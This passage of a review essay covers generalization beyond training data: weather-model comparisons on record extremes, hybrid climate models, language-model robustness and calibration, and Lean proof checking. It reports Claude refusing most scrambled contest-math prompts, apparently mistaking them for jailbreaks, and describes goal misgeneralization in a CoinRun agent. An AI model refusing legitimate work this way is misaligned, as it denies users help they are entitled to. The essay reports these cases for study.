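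The third benchmark combines a generator that draws a vehicle at a requested distance with a network that estimates the distance from the picture. The winning verifier settled 20 of the 21 properties, proving 8 and refuting 12. Because the two networks were trained together, a proof that they agree is little evidence that the estimator works on real photographs. Verifiers are now fast enough at this scale, and the harder problem is to show that a generator covers the conditions a system will encounter.

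### Inputs and concepts outside the proof

A proof is most useful when people can tell whether it covers a new input. ACAS Xu's inputs are five numbers with physical meanings, so a simple program can check whether the current readings lie within a proved range, though not whether the readings are right. The inputs describe only one other aircraft, so none of the ten properties can account for a second one that makes the recommended turn dangerous.

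Proofs about image classifiers usually cover only small regions around particular test images, and a new photograph will almost never fall inside one of them. The 66.0% proof rate for the CIFAR-10 classifier therefore describes a test set and, like an accuracy score, may not carry over to photographs from a different distribution. A car could run the verifier on each new frame, and 0.09 seconds per frame is nearly fast enough. But without the correct label, the verifier could prove only that small changes to the image don't change the classifier's answer. That answer may still be wrong, for example if the classifier labels a new kind of vehicle as a familiar one.

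A verifier would also miss a reasoning shortcut, because it works only with the network's outputs. If the dashcam detector had swapped red lights and cars in front, the formula would give the same probability for every frame, and every proof would still succeed.

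## Weather forecasts beyond the historical record

Weather forecasting is a good test of whether built-in physics helps when conditions go beyond the training data, because forecasters know the equations that govern the movement of air and can check each forecast within days. Data-driven models, physics-based models and hybrids of the two all forecast the same events, some of which are hotter, colder or windier than anything previously recorded in the same place.

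A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses equations for fluid motion and heat to calculate how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture change over each short time step. Researchers usually compare other models with the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The IFS produces a single high-resolution forecast, called HRES, and an ensemble of 50 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions.

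A data-driven weather model learns a function that turns the state of the atmosphere at one time into the state 6 to 24 hours later. To forecast further ahead, the model applies the function repeatedly. Engineers train the model on about 40 years of past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere. The function contains no equations of motion, but the European Centre produced ERA5 by combining observations with a version of its physics-based forecast model, the IFS, so the training examples reflect much physical knowledge.

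### The case against data-driven models

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained FourCastNet, a data-driven weather model, on data with strong cyclones removed. The retrained model could not accurately forecast the strongest cyclones, although it forecast ordinary weather about as well as before. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, which suggests that it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

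In a larger study, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used records that were actually broken. They defined a record as a value more extreme than any from 1979 to 2017 in the same grid cell and calendar month. They counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land outside Antarctica in 2020. One heatwave can produce many of these records because it covers many cells and lasts for days.

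Three data-driven models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, were mostly more accurate than HRES over all weather. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made), and its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days. The data-driven models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be.

The data-driven models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap on forecasts near the most extreme local value in the training data. HRES's error on cold records stayed nearly constant however large the margin, and it underestimated extreme heat and wind only mildly. The researchers attribute this to its physical equations, which continue to apply beyond the old record. They also found that the data-driven models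 tended to fail on the same events, so averaging several of them would help less than averaging models with independent errors.

Zhang and colleagues, however, cite a study in which GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well, perhaps because the storm resembled past extremes in other regions. Weather that breaks a local record is therefore not always new to a model trained on global data. For example, the United Kingdom first reached 40 °C in July 2022, but many other places in ERA5 are often hotter than that.

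### How training on squared error mutes extremes

In October 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argued that much of the apparent failure came from how researchers had compared the models. Data-driven models that give a single forecast are usually trained to minimize squared error. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the worst of them. HRES instead gives one physically possible outcome.

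Suppose a place's temperatures vary around normal with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and a physics-based forecast equals the true departure from normal plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 °C. If both are normally distributed, the average true departure for a given forecast is 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8 times the forecast. A data-driven model with the same information, trained on squared error, would learn to predict this smaller departure. The table shows the root-mean-square error of each.

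| Forecast | All days | Days 10 °C above normal | Days 15 °C above normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 2.0 °C | 2.0 °C | 2.0 °C |
| 0.8 × physics-based | 1.8 °C | 2.6 °C | 3.4 °C |

The second forecast is better over all days but worse on extreme ones, and its average shortfall grows in proportion to the extreme, from 2 °C to 3 °C. This resembles what Zhang and colleagues found, but the second forecast has no cap and contains the same information as the physics-based forecast, because multiplying it by 1.25 recovers that forecast.

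Real data-driven models might still extrapolate badly, but the pattern of errors is not enough to show that they do. Van Velthoven and colleagues cite work by Biegert and colleagues, who applied the same kind of statistical correction to data-driven and physics-based forecasts. After correction, the data-driven forecasts often contained more information about extremes than HRES. However, Biegert and colleagues fitted the correction to the same data they used to evaluate it, so forecasters might gain less in practice.

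### Scoring only the events that happened

An evaluation restricted to records also favours models that exaggerate. The Brier score shows why. If a forecast gives an event the probability p, its score is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Suppose a record falls on 30% of days with a certain weather pattern. A model that always gives 30% has an average score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, and a model that always gives 60% scores 0.30. If we count only the days when the record fell, the scores become 0.49 and 0.16, so the model that exaggerates wins. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

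Selecting extreme outcomes can also make a perfect forecast of the average look biased. Suppose the temperature is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42 °C, so the perfect forecast is 40. Among outcomes above 39 °C, the average is 41, so the forecast is 1 °C too low. Among those above 41 °C, it is 2 °C too low. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove in general that, for a fixed state of knowledge, raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall.

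Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma and separately checked the cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors, so the selection effect cannot explain their whole result.

### Two versions of the truth

Their result also depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. Following the usual convention, Zhang and colleagues mainly scored the data-driven models against ERA5 but scored HRES against HRES-fc0, the atmospheric state from which each HRES forecast starts. These two datasets disagree about most records. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, with only 317,268 in common.

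Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, using the same reference for every model. The table shows the errors in forecasts of observed records made two days ahead, with the same dataset used to identify the records and measure the errors.

| Records | Reference | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | ERA5 | 2.27 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.48 °C |
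| Heat | HRES-fc0 | 1.16 °C | 1.80 °C | 1.85 °C |
| Wind | ERA5 | 1.35 m/s | 1.59 m/s | 1.60 m/s |
| Wind | HRES-fc0 | 1.01 m/s | 1.52 m/s | 1.60 m/s |

If we score each model against its own reference, HRES has the lower heat error, as in the original study (1.16 °C against 1.42 °C for GraphCast). But GraphCast does better when we score both against ERA5. This weakens the claim about heat, though Zhang and colleagues had also found HRES ahead of a version of GraphCast fine-tuned on HRES-fc0 when they scored both against that dataset.

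The wind result is more robust because HRES had the smaller error on observed wind records with either reference. But when both models predicted a wind record, GraphCast was more accurate when measured against ERA5.

### Scoring a whole ensemble

An ensemble gives a range of outcomes, so its average can stay below a record while some members exceed it. Researchers often score it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

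CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and y is the temperature that occurs. The term 1(y ≤ z) equals 1 if y is at most z, and 0 otherwise. The integral therefore adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. Like the Brier score, the CRPS is proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

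To focus on records, Van Velthoven and colleagues integrate only over temperatures above the old record. In their example, the forecast is a normal distribution with mean 41 °C and standard deviation 1 °C, and the old record is 40 °C. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, this tail score is about 1.45 °C. If it reaches only 38 °C, the score is about 0.60 °C, because the forecast gave a record an 84% chance. The score therefore penalises false alarms as well as missed records.

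### AI ensembles on record heat

Wessel and colleagues compared the IFS ensemble with two data-driven ensembles from Google, GenCast and WeatherNext 2. They evaluated forecasts up to five days ahead for all land areas in 2022, with HRES-fc0 as the main reference. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 11% to 21% for GenCast and 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

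These percentages cover only records that happened, so exaggerated forecasts can also score well. A statistically corrected version of the IFS ensemble did just as well, at 9% to 16%, but it predicted records too often. Records occurred only 72% as often as its three-day forecasts predicted.

The Brier scores are better evidence because they include false alarms. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% lower than the uncorrected IFS ensemble's, GenCast's was 21% lower and the corrected IFS ensemble's was 14% lower. The two AI ensembles were also well calibrated. Records occurred within about 6% of the rate that each of them predicted, but 48% more often than the uncorrected IFS ensemble predicted.

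The advantage was smaller at 5,778 weather stations, where the AI ensembles' Brier scores for records were 7% to 19% lower than those of the IFS ensemble. The AI ensembles missed about half of the station records entirely, while the IFS ensemble missed 62% to 63%. When scored against ERA5, the IFS ensemble had better Brier scores for records at some lead times.

These results do not fully test extrapolation. Wessel and colleagues defined records relative to 1979–2017, but Van Velthoven and colleagues report that this version of WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021. Some of the records may therefore fall within the range of its training data. The study also covers only heat, and only the 2022 version of the IFS ensemble, which has since moved to a finer grid.

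### Far beyond the old record

Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided the first problem by using records from 1979 to 2021 as the boundary. They compared four AI ensembles with the IFS ensemble in 2022, mainly against ERA5, and moved the threshold steadily further from the old record:

threshold = r + k × s

Here r is the old record for a place and month, and s is the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's highest temperature. At k = 2, a heat event must exceed the old record by two standard deviations.

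Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' tail scores for heat were 18% to 34% better than the IFS ensemble's at the old record and 55% to 62% better at k = 2. Ten days ahead, they were 2% to 10% better at the old record and 26% to 46% better at k = 2. We would expect the opposite pattern if data-driven models simply broke down beyond their training data.

However, only 28 heat cases exceeded the threshold at k = 2, and some may have belonged to the same heatwave. The IFS ensemble predicted such events about eight times as often as they happened, so the AI ensembles' advantage came mostly from raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, three of the four AI ensembles did worse than the IFS ensemble. The IFS ensemble may also have been at a disadvantage because the records came from ERA5, whose climate differs slightly from that of the 2022 IFS.

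The cold records are better evidence of extrapolation. In two-day forecasts, 203 cases exceeded the threshold at k = 2, and all four AI ensembles had lower tail scores on those cases than the IFS ensemble. WeatherNext 2 averaged 0.38 °C, compared with 0.74 °C for the IFS ensemble.

The advantage was less consistent for wind. At the old record, three of the AI ensembles beat the IFS ensemble at every lead time tested. At k = 2 and a lead time of ten days, two of those three did about 5% worse than the IFS ensemble. The fourth, a small version of GenCast with a coarser grid, did worse than the IFS ensemble throughout.

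### Cyclone tracks and peak winds

The difference between temperature and wind also appears in forecasts of tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) studied 178 cyclones whose winds reached at least 64 knots. It scored each ensemble on how strongly its predicted positions clustered around the storm's actual position. On the 41 storms from 2025 that had enough data, WeatherNext 2 beat the IFS ensemble about 90% of the time and GenCast did so 78% of the time. An earlier version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, beat the IFS ensemble on 68% of 106 storms from 2021 to 2023.

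In 2025, both AI ensembles placed the strongest winds more accurately than the IFS ensemble, but underestimated the peak winds. The IFS ensemble's average peak wind was within 10% of the reference. The training data may be partly responsible, because ERA5 itself underestimates the maximum winds in cyclones. Fine-tuning both AI models on HRES-fc0, which has stronger winds, did not remove the bias.

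The AI models learned how wind relates to pressure. Cyclones with stronger winds have lower central pressure, and the rank correlation between wind speed and pressure was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for GenCast, close to −0.88 in HRES-fc0. WeatherNext 2 learned this even though its training scored each variable at each location separately and never directly rewarded a realistic relationship between variables.

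These tests mainly cover rare events, and most of the storms were probably no stronger than some in the training data. The results also depend on the models and years chosen. Chalumeau and colleagues cite another benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted cyclone tracks better than the AI ensembles tested.

### Accurate forecasts without the butterfly effect

A model can forecast well without reproducing all of the physics. In the atmosphere, very small disturbances grow extremely fast and then spread to larger scales. This butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, however precise the measurements. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the data-driven models they trained did not show this effect. Small differences in the starting state grew at the same slow rate whatever their size.

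They also trained models to run backwards, predicting yesterday's weather from today's. These predictions were useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the forecasting models. Running the physical equations backwards fails quickly because friction and mixing smooth out small differences, so reversing these processes makes tiny errors enormous.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both findings to coarse training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest processes. They tested this in a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models trained on all the variables at very short intervals showed rapid error growth, as in the butterfly effect, and their backward predictions failed as they should. But their forecasts of the slow variables had about seven times the error of forecasts from models trained only on those variables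 at longer intervals. Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. Its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps, but for only 2.0 days with 1-hour steps.

On this account, data-driven models forecast well because they learn how small-scale processes usually affect large-scale weather, without simulating those processes. These effects might change in a much warmer climate, and the training data would contain no examples of the change.

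### A hybrid model in a warmer climate

Good forecasts of record heatwaves a few days ahead are weak evidence that a model can simulate a warmer climate. A short forecast starts from the measured state of the atmosphere, which may already contain the beginnings of the heatwave. A climate simulation runs for years, so the starting state soon stops mattering and small errors can accumulate.

Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, introduced NeuralGCM, a hybrid designed for both tasks. It calculates the rate of change of the atmosphere's state x as

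dx/dt = D(x) + N(x)

D comes from the equations for large-scale air movement and heat. N is a neural network that estimates, one vertical column of air at a time, the effect of processes the equations leave out, such as cloud formation, rain and radiation. Earlier hybrids usually inserted a separately trained network into a physics-based model, which often made the simulation unstable. NeuralGCM's training runs the equations and the network together to forecast up to five days ahead, then adjusts the network to reduce the forecast's error.

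The hybrid model, NeuralGCM, seemed to handle mild distribution shift better than GraphCast. Kochkov and colleagues trained both on data up to 2017 and tested them on 2018 to 2022. GraphCast's errors increased as the test years got further from the training data, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. NeuralGCM was less reliable in long simulations. Only 22 of 37 runs remained stable for 40 years, though all 22 followed the observed warming trend when given the historical sea temperatures.

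The researchers then warmed the sea surface uniformly. With 1 or 2 °C of warming, NeuralGCM reproduced some well-established features of a warmer climate, but with 4 °C its response no longer matched expectations. The simulations with warmer seas also drifted over time.

A newer version, also trained on satellite measurements of rainfall, did better in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026). The study ran it for 36 simulated years with seas 2 or 4 °C warmer and compared the results with those of seven physics-based models.

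| Response per 1 °C of sea warming | Physics-based models, +4 °C | NeuralGCM, +2 °C | NeuralGCM, +4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming of air near the surface | 1.05 °C | 0.97 °C | 0.75 °C |
| Increase in precipitation | 3.4% | 4.2% | 4.1% |

At +2 °C, NeuralGCM's warming is close to that of the physics-based models. At +4 °C, the air in NeuralGCM warms by about 3.0 °C in total, compared with 4.2 °C in the physics-based models. Chen and colleagues expected some shortfall, because NeuralGCM does not simulate how land responds to warming. The gap was smaller in one-year runs, where the air warmed by 0.89 °C per degree.

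NeuralGCM made larger errors higher up, cooling the tropical lower stratosphere much more than the physics-based models did. The stratosphere has cooled in recent decades while the surface warmed, mainly because carbon dioxide increased and ozone declined. Neither gas is an input to NeuralGCM, so Chen and colleagues think it learned a correlation between a warmer surface and a cooler stratosphere. Only the sea temperature changed in the experiment, so there was no physical reason for such strong cooling. This is a spurious correlation, like the one between cows and green pastures, in a model whose equations of motion are correct.

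NeuralGCM's winds were also wrong in places. In the physics-based models, the jet streams moved about 0.4 degrees of latitude towards the poles per degree of warming, but NeuralGCM's southern jet moved about 0.6 degrees towards the equator. Chen and colleagues suggest several causes, including weaknesses in how the network represents rain and heating, and training that covered only part of the stratosphere.

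The equations may have helped NeuralGCM extrapolate as far as it did, but they did not protect the behaviour that came from the network. Agreement with physics-based models does not establish that a simulation is right either, because nobody has observed a world with seas 4 °C warmer, and those models have their own errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest also using physics by adding extremes simulated by physics-based models to the training data of a data-driven model.

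### Past climate trends without equations of motion

Equations of motion gave no clear advantage in simulating the climate trends of recent decades. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) compared regional trends from 1981 to 2014 in NeuralGCM, in ACE2, a purely data-driven climate model, and in physics-based models. All the models used historical sea temperatures and sea ice as inputs.

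ACE2 came closest to the observed pattern of warming at different heights in the northern mid-latitudes. Both NeuralGCM and ACE2 captured the warming high above the tropics, which the physics-based models overestimated. NeuralGCM's equations gave it no benefit, which surprised the researchers. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the equations, because ACE2 also differs from NeuralGCM in receiving the carbon dioxide concentration as an input and in training on a longer period.

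Both models had trained on most of these years, so this was not a test of extrapolation either. They still underestimated the increase in extreme heat in the southwestern United States, a trend that the physics-based models captured. Rucker and colleagues suggest that data-driven and hybrid models may need a better representation of the land surface to get such extremes right.

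## Language models: broad training data and external checkers

No weather model can train on a climate that nobody has observed, but many other inputs are unfamiliar only because the training set was small. Large language models train on a large share of everything people have published. Dietterich describes a strategy of training on all the data engineers can find, then adding artificial variation such as rotated images and simulated snow. A network trained this way has features for most things people know about. Dietterich expects that a Onewheel board would still be new to such a network, but that the network should have the right features to represent it and separate it from all known objects.

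### Where CLIP's robustness came from

Early evidence for this argument came from CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that learned to match images with their captions using a very large collection from the internet. Among standard image classifiers, accuracy on shifted images is almost linearly related to accuracy on familiar photographs, but CLIP did much better on shifted images than this relationship would suggest. For example, if classifiers that get 75% of ordinary photographs right usually get 60% of sketches right, a model that gets 75% of the photographs and 70% of the sketches right has ten percentage points of extra robustness.

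*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested the possible explanations for CLIP's robustness and ruled out training set size, the use of language and the training rule that rewards matching pairs. Switching the training images from ImageNet, a curated set of labelled photographs, to YFCC, a more varied set of Flickr photographs, changed robustness substantially. More data of the same kind would therefore probably not have had the same effect.

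Not all researchers accepted this explanation. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) describes one group that credited the diversity of the images and another that found captions useful when the dataset was large and the captions were descriptive and consistent. Neither explanation involves variables or rules fixed by hand. Broader pretraining also helped models handle unfamiliar moths and improved their calibration under distribution shift.

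### Familiar problems with altered numbers and wording

A model may have seen a kind of problem many times and still fail when the details change. To test this, Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic in 2024. They turned 100 school-level word problems from a public benchmark into templates, then varied the names and numbers to make 50 new versions of each. Accuracy fell across the 25 language models they tested, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In a harder version, adding a single clause to a problem cut accuracy by up to 65%.

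Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main test on 20 of those models. The 5,000 new problems are not independent, because a model that struggles with a template tends to fail many of its 50 versions. The score on the originals also depends on only 100 answers, so one lucky answer raises it by a percentage point. When the analysis allowed for differences between templates, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained half of these significant changes. For five of the eight models, the change was not significant with any of four other prompt formats.

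Those were small models by today's standards, and stronger ones do better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 problems. Distracting information caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the stronger models mostly handled changes in format and wording.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) made much stranger changes to problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. They scrambled the text in 13 ways, for instance by reversing every word or interleaving two problems letter by letter. In nearly every case, they told the model how to undo the change. Average accuracy across the 13 ways fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% and 53% for two smaller open-weight models. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus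 4.6, mainly because the model refused to answer.

Even the strong models were less accurate on some versions of the problems. Gemini scored 99% when the text of the 2024 problems ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Language models process text in tokens, which are often several letters long, and scrambling breaks these up. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) also reports that frontier models lose accuracy on some altered olympiad problems. The alterations include typing errors, irrelevant information and expert edits that exploit mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions.

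The AIME problems were public before these tests, so a model that unscrambled one may have recognised it. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, reduces this risk by publishing the human solutions only after the test. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of its ten problems, and ProofCouncil, an academic system that uses Astra more extensively, solved nine. Recall of published solutions is unlikely to explain these results. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none of the problems, and all its submissions contained major errors.

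### Confidence before and after preference training

A user also needs to know which answers are likely to be wrong. Developers produce a base model by training a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They then train the base model to follow instructions, partly through preference training, which rewards the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's confidence by sampling many answers to the same question and grouping them by meaning. If 7 of 10 answers mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. By this measure, base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated on four sets of questions, provided they answered directly in a word or a sentence.

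Their explanation is that miscalibration leaves an easy way to reduce the training loss. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. If each question has two possible answers, the average loss is

−[0.6 × ln(0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.3)] ≈ 0.696

Lowering the confidence to 60% cuts the loss to 0.673. Long training should produce such a simple improvement, but only if the network can predict its answer before it generates the first word.

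That condition often fails in chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues found that such reasoning broke calibration even in base models. Instruction training with reinforcement learning also broke it, as they expected, because this training no longer minimises the loss in the calculation above. The explanation also assumes that the questions resemble a reasonably large part of the pretraining data, so it does not imply that models will be calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

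*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise reports that instruction and preference training harm calibration even when accuracy improves. Models are also significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. Scoring rules may encourage overconfidence, because most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. If a wrong answer scored −1, guessing would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so abstaining would be better. First Proof introduced negative scores for this reason.

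*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes another proposed cause, "preference collapse", in which training concentrates probability on the answer people prefer and takes it away from alternatives that may be correct. Asking a model to state its confidence in words does not reliably help. These statements also tend to be overconfident, perhaps because the model imitates how people express uncertainty.

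Researchers are trying to restore the calibration that preference training removes. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the base model to correct the confidence of its later version, without labelled answers. *CALIBER* (2026) adds rewards for stating well-calibrated confidence both before and after reasoning. Corrections learned on familiar questions could still fail on unfamiliar ones, as temperature scaling often does. Developers and benchmark designers seldom measure calibration, so figures for the strongest current models are scarce.

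### Goals that matched only in training

A model can also keep its skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed this in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often missed the coin and ran competently to the end of the level.

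The researchers specified the goal correctly, since the reward was always for the coin. But reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward on every training level, so training could not distinguish the two goals. The same underspecification lets a neuro-symbolic model swap pedestrians and red lights.

More varied training reduced the error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level. The training levels did not have to include every position, but someone had to realise that position mattered. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent also generalised to the correct goal when it kept learning on the new levels without any information about rewards there.

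Claude's refusals in the scrambled-text test may be a milder case of trained behaviour carrying over to the wrong setting. Claude refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols, although they contained only contest mathematics. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safeguards treated the scrambled text as a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training. If so, the safeguards responded to disguised text, which often accompanies a harmful request, rather than to actual harm. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the refusals could have come from a separate filter rather than the model.

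### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker examines only a model's answer, so the result does not depend on the model's training data or confidence. The most widely used checker for new mathematics is probably Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write theorems and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Unlike a neural network verifier, Lean checks only one finished output, so the size of the network that produced it does not matter.

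Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement says what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, illustrates this with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It is still well-formed, but Lean will not accept a proof of it. People usually discover this kind of mistake because every attempt at a proof fails. As with specifications for neural networks, a statement that is too weak is more dangerous than a false one. If someone allowed only positive numbers but required n to be a multiple of 4, Lean would accept an argument that Fermat knew, and the general theorem would remain unproved.

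A mild version of this problem arose with OpenAI's 2026 proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists in four dimensions. OpenAI submitted the proof to a committee of five experts. In its statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee explains that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

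In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues said they had to check the definitions and problem statements against the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof against the informal argument. The informal argument ran to 1,147 pages, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, a problem no proof checker would detect.

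Other AI-written proofs need similar scrutiny. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena counts around 38 cases in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of those papers claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

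Reading the formal statement can itself be a large job. The classification of finite simple groups is one of the longest theorems in mathematics, and the company Axiom Math's formal statement of it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant definitions carefully. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A garbled classification would probably be false, like the garbled version of Fermat's theorem, and therefore impossible to prove.

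The checker may also contain errors. Lean had a soundness bug, which could let it accept an invalid proof. Very large proofs are also hard to check in practice. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Even when a theorem is stated correctly, Lean can check only that it follows from a set of equations, not that the equations describe the physical world. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a Lean-checked proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can produce unlimited speeds in a finite time, even when a fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. A real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so the equations stop describing real fluids under the conditions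 in the theorem.

### Probabilistic programs written for one situation

Most questions outside mathematics have no formal proof, but a language model can still use another program for part of the work. In program-aided reasoning, the model translates a word problem into Python code, which an interpreter runs. *Reasoning, Code, or Both* (2026) found this method less robust than written reasoning on GSM-Symbolic. Current models seldom need help with arithmetic, and if they translate a problem wrongly, the interpreter runs the wrong solution "with certainty". DeepProbLog has the same weakness, since it can misread two digits and then add them correctly.

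A language model can also write a probabilistic program, which describes uncertain quantities and how they depend on one another. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) tested whether people reason as if they build a small model of this kind for each new situation. Their system writes a new program for each story, so it doesn't need a list of variables fixed in advance, which the theorems of Richens and Everitt require.

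The system first uses a language model to translate the observations and questions into code. The model then writes down relevant background knowledge, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which variables depend on which. Finally, it turns this description into a complete program. At each stage before the last, the model generates several candidates, scores them and keeps the best. In the last stage, the system uses the first program that runs.

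The program answers questions by rejection sampling, which simulates the situation many times and discards every run that contradicts the observations. Suppose Kay is equally likely to be strong or weak, and loses a tug-of-war match 20% of the time if strong and 70% if weak. In 1,000 runs, Kay is strong and loses in about 100, and is weak and loses in about 350. After a loss, the probability that Kay is strong is 100/450, or 22%. If we then learn that Kay had a shoulder injury, which raises the chance of losing to 65% if strong and 80% if weak, the probability becomes 325/725, or 45%. The loss now lowers it only slightly from the initial 50%.

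Wong and colleagues wrote short stories about tug-of-war, canoe races and a biathlon. Participants read which athletes had won or lost and answered eight questions about each story. Three questions asked about a lasting trait such as strength, three asked about something that varied between matches, such as effort, and two asked for predictions. Participants gave five answers to each question on a 100-point scale, so the researchers could record each person's uncertainty as well as their best guess.

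| Experiment | What the stories contained | Participants who judged them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A full description of the variables and how they interact | 78 |
| 2 | The names of the main variables only | 80 |
| 3 | The same, plus new details invented by other participants | 20 |

The invented details in the third experiment included injuries and energy drinks. The first two experiments used 18 stories, and the third used 9, all about tug-of-war or canoe races.

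The researchers used the language model Llama 3.1 70B to write the programs. They compared these programs with the same model answering directly, the same model using chain-of-thought reasoning, and, in the first two experiments, programs written by hand. They measured how well each method's average answers matched people's averages, and how far its distribution of answers was from theirs. As a benchmark, they repeatedly split the participants in half and compared the two halves' answers.

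The generated programs generally matched people about as well as one half of the participants matched the other. They matched people better than the language model alone did, with or without chain-of-thought reasoning. The advantage was greatest in the third experiment, where the hand-written programs could not be used because they had no variables for the new details.

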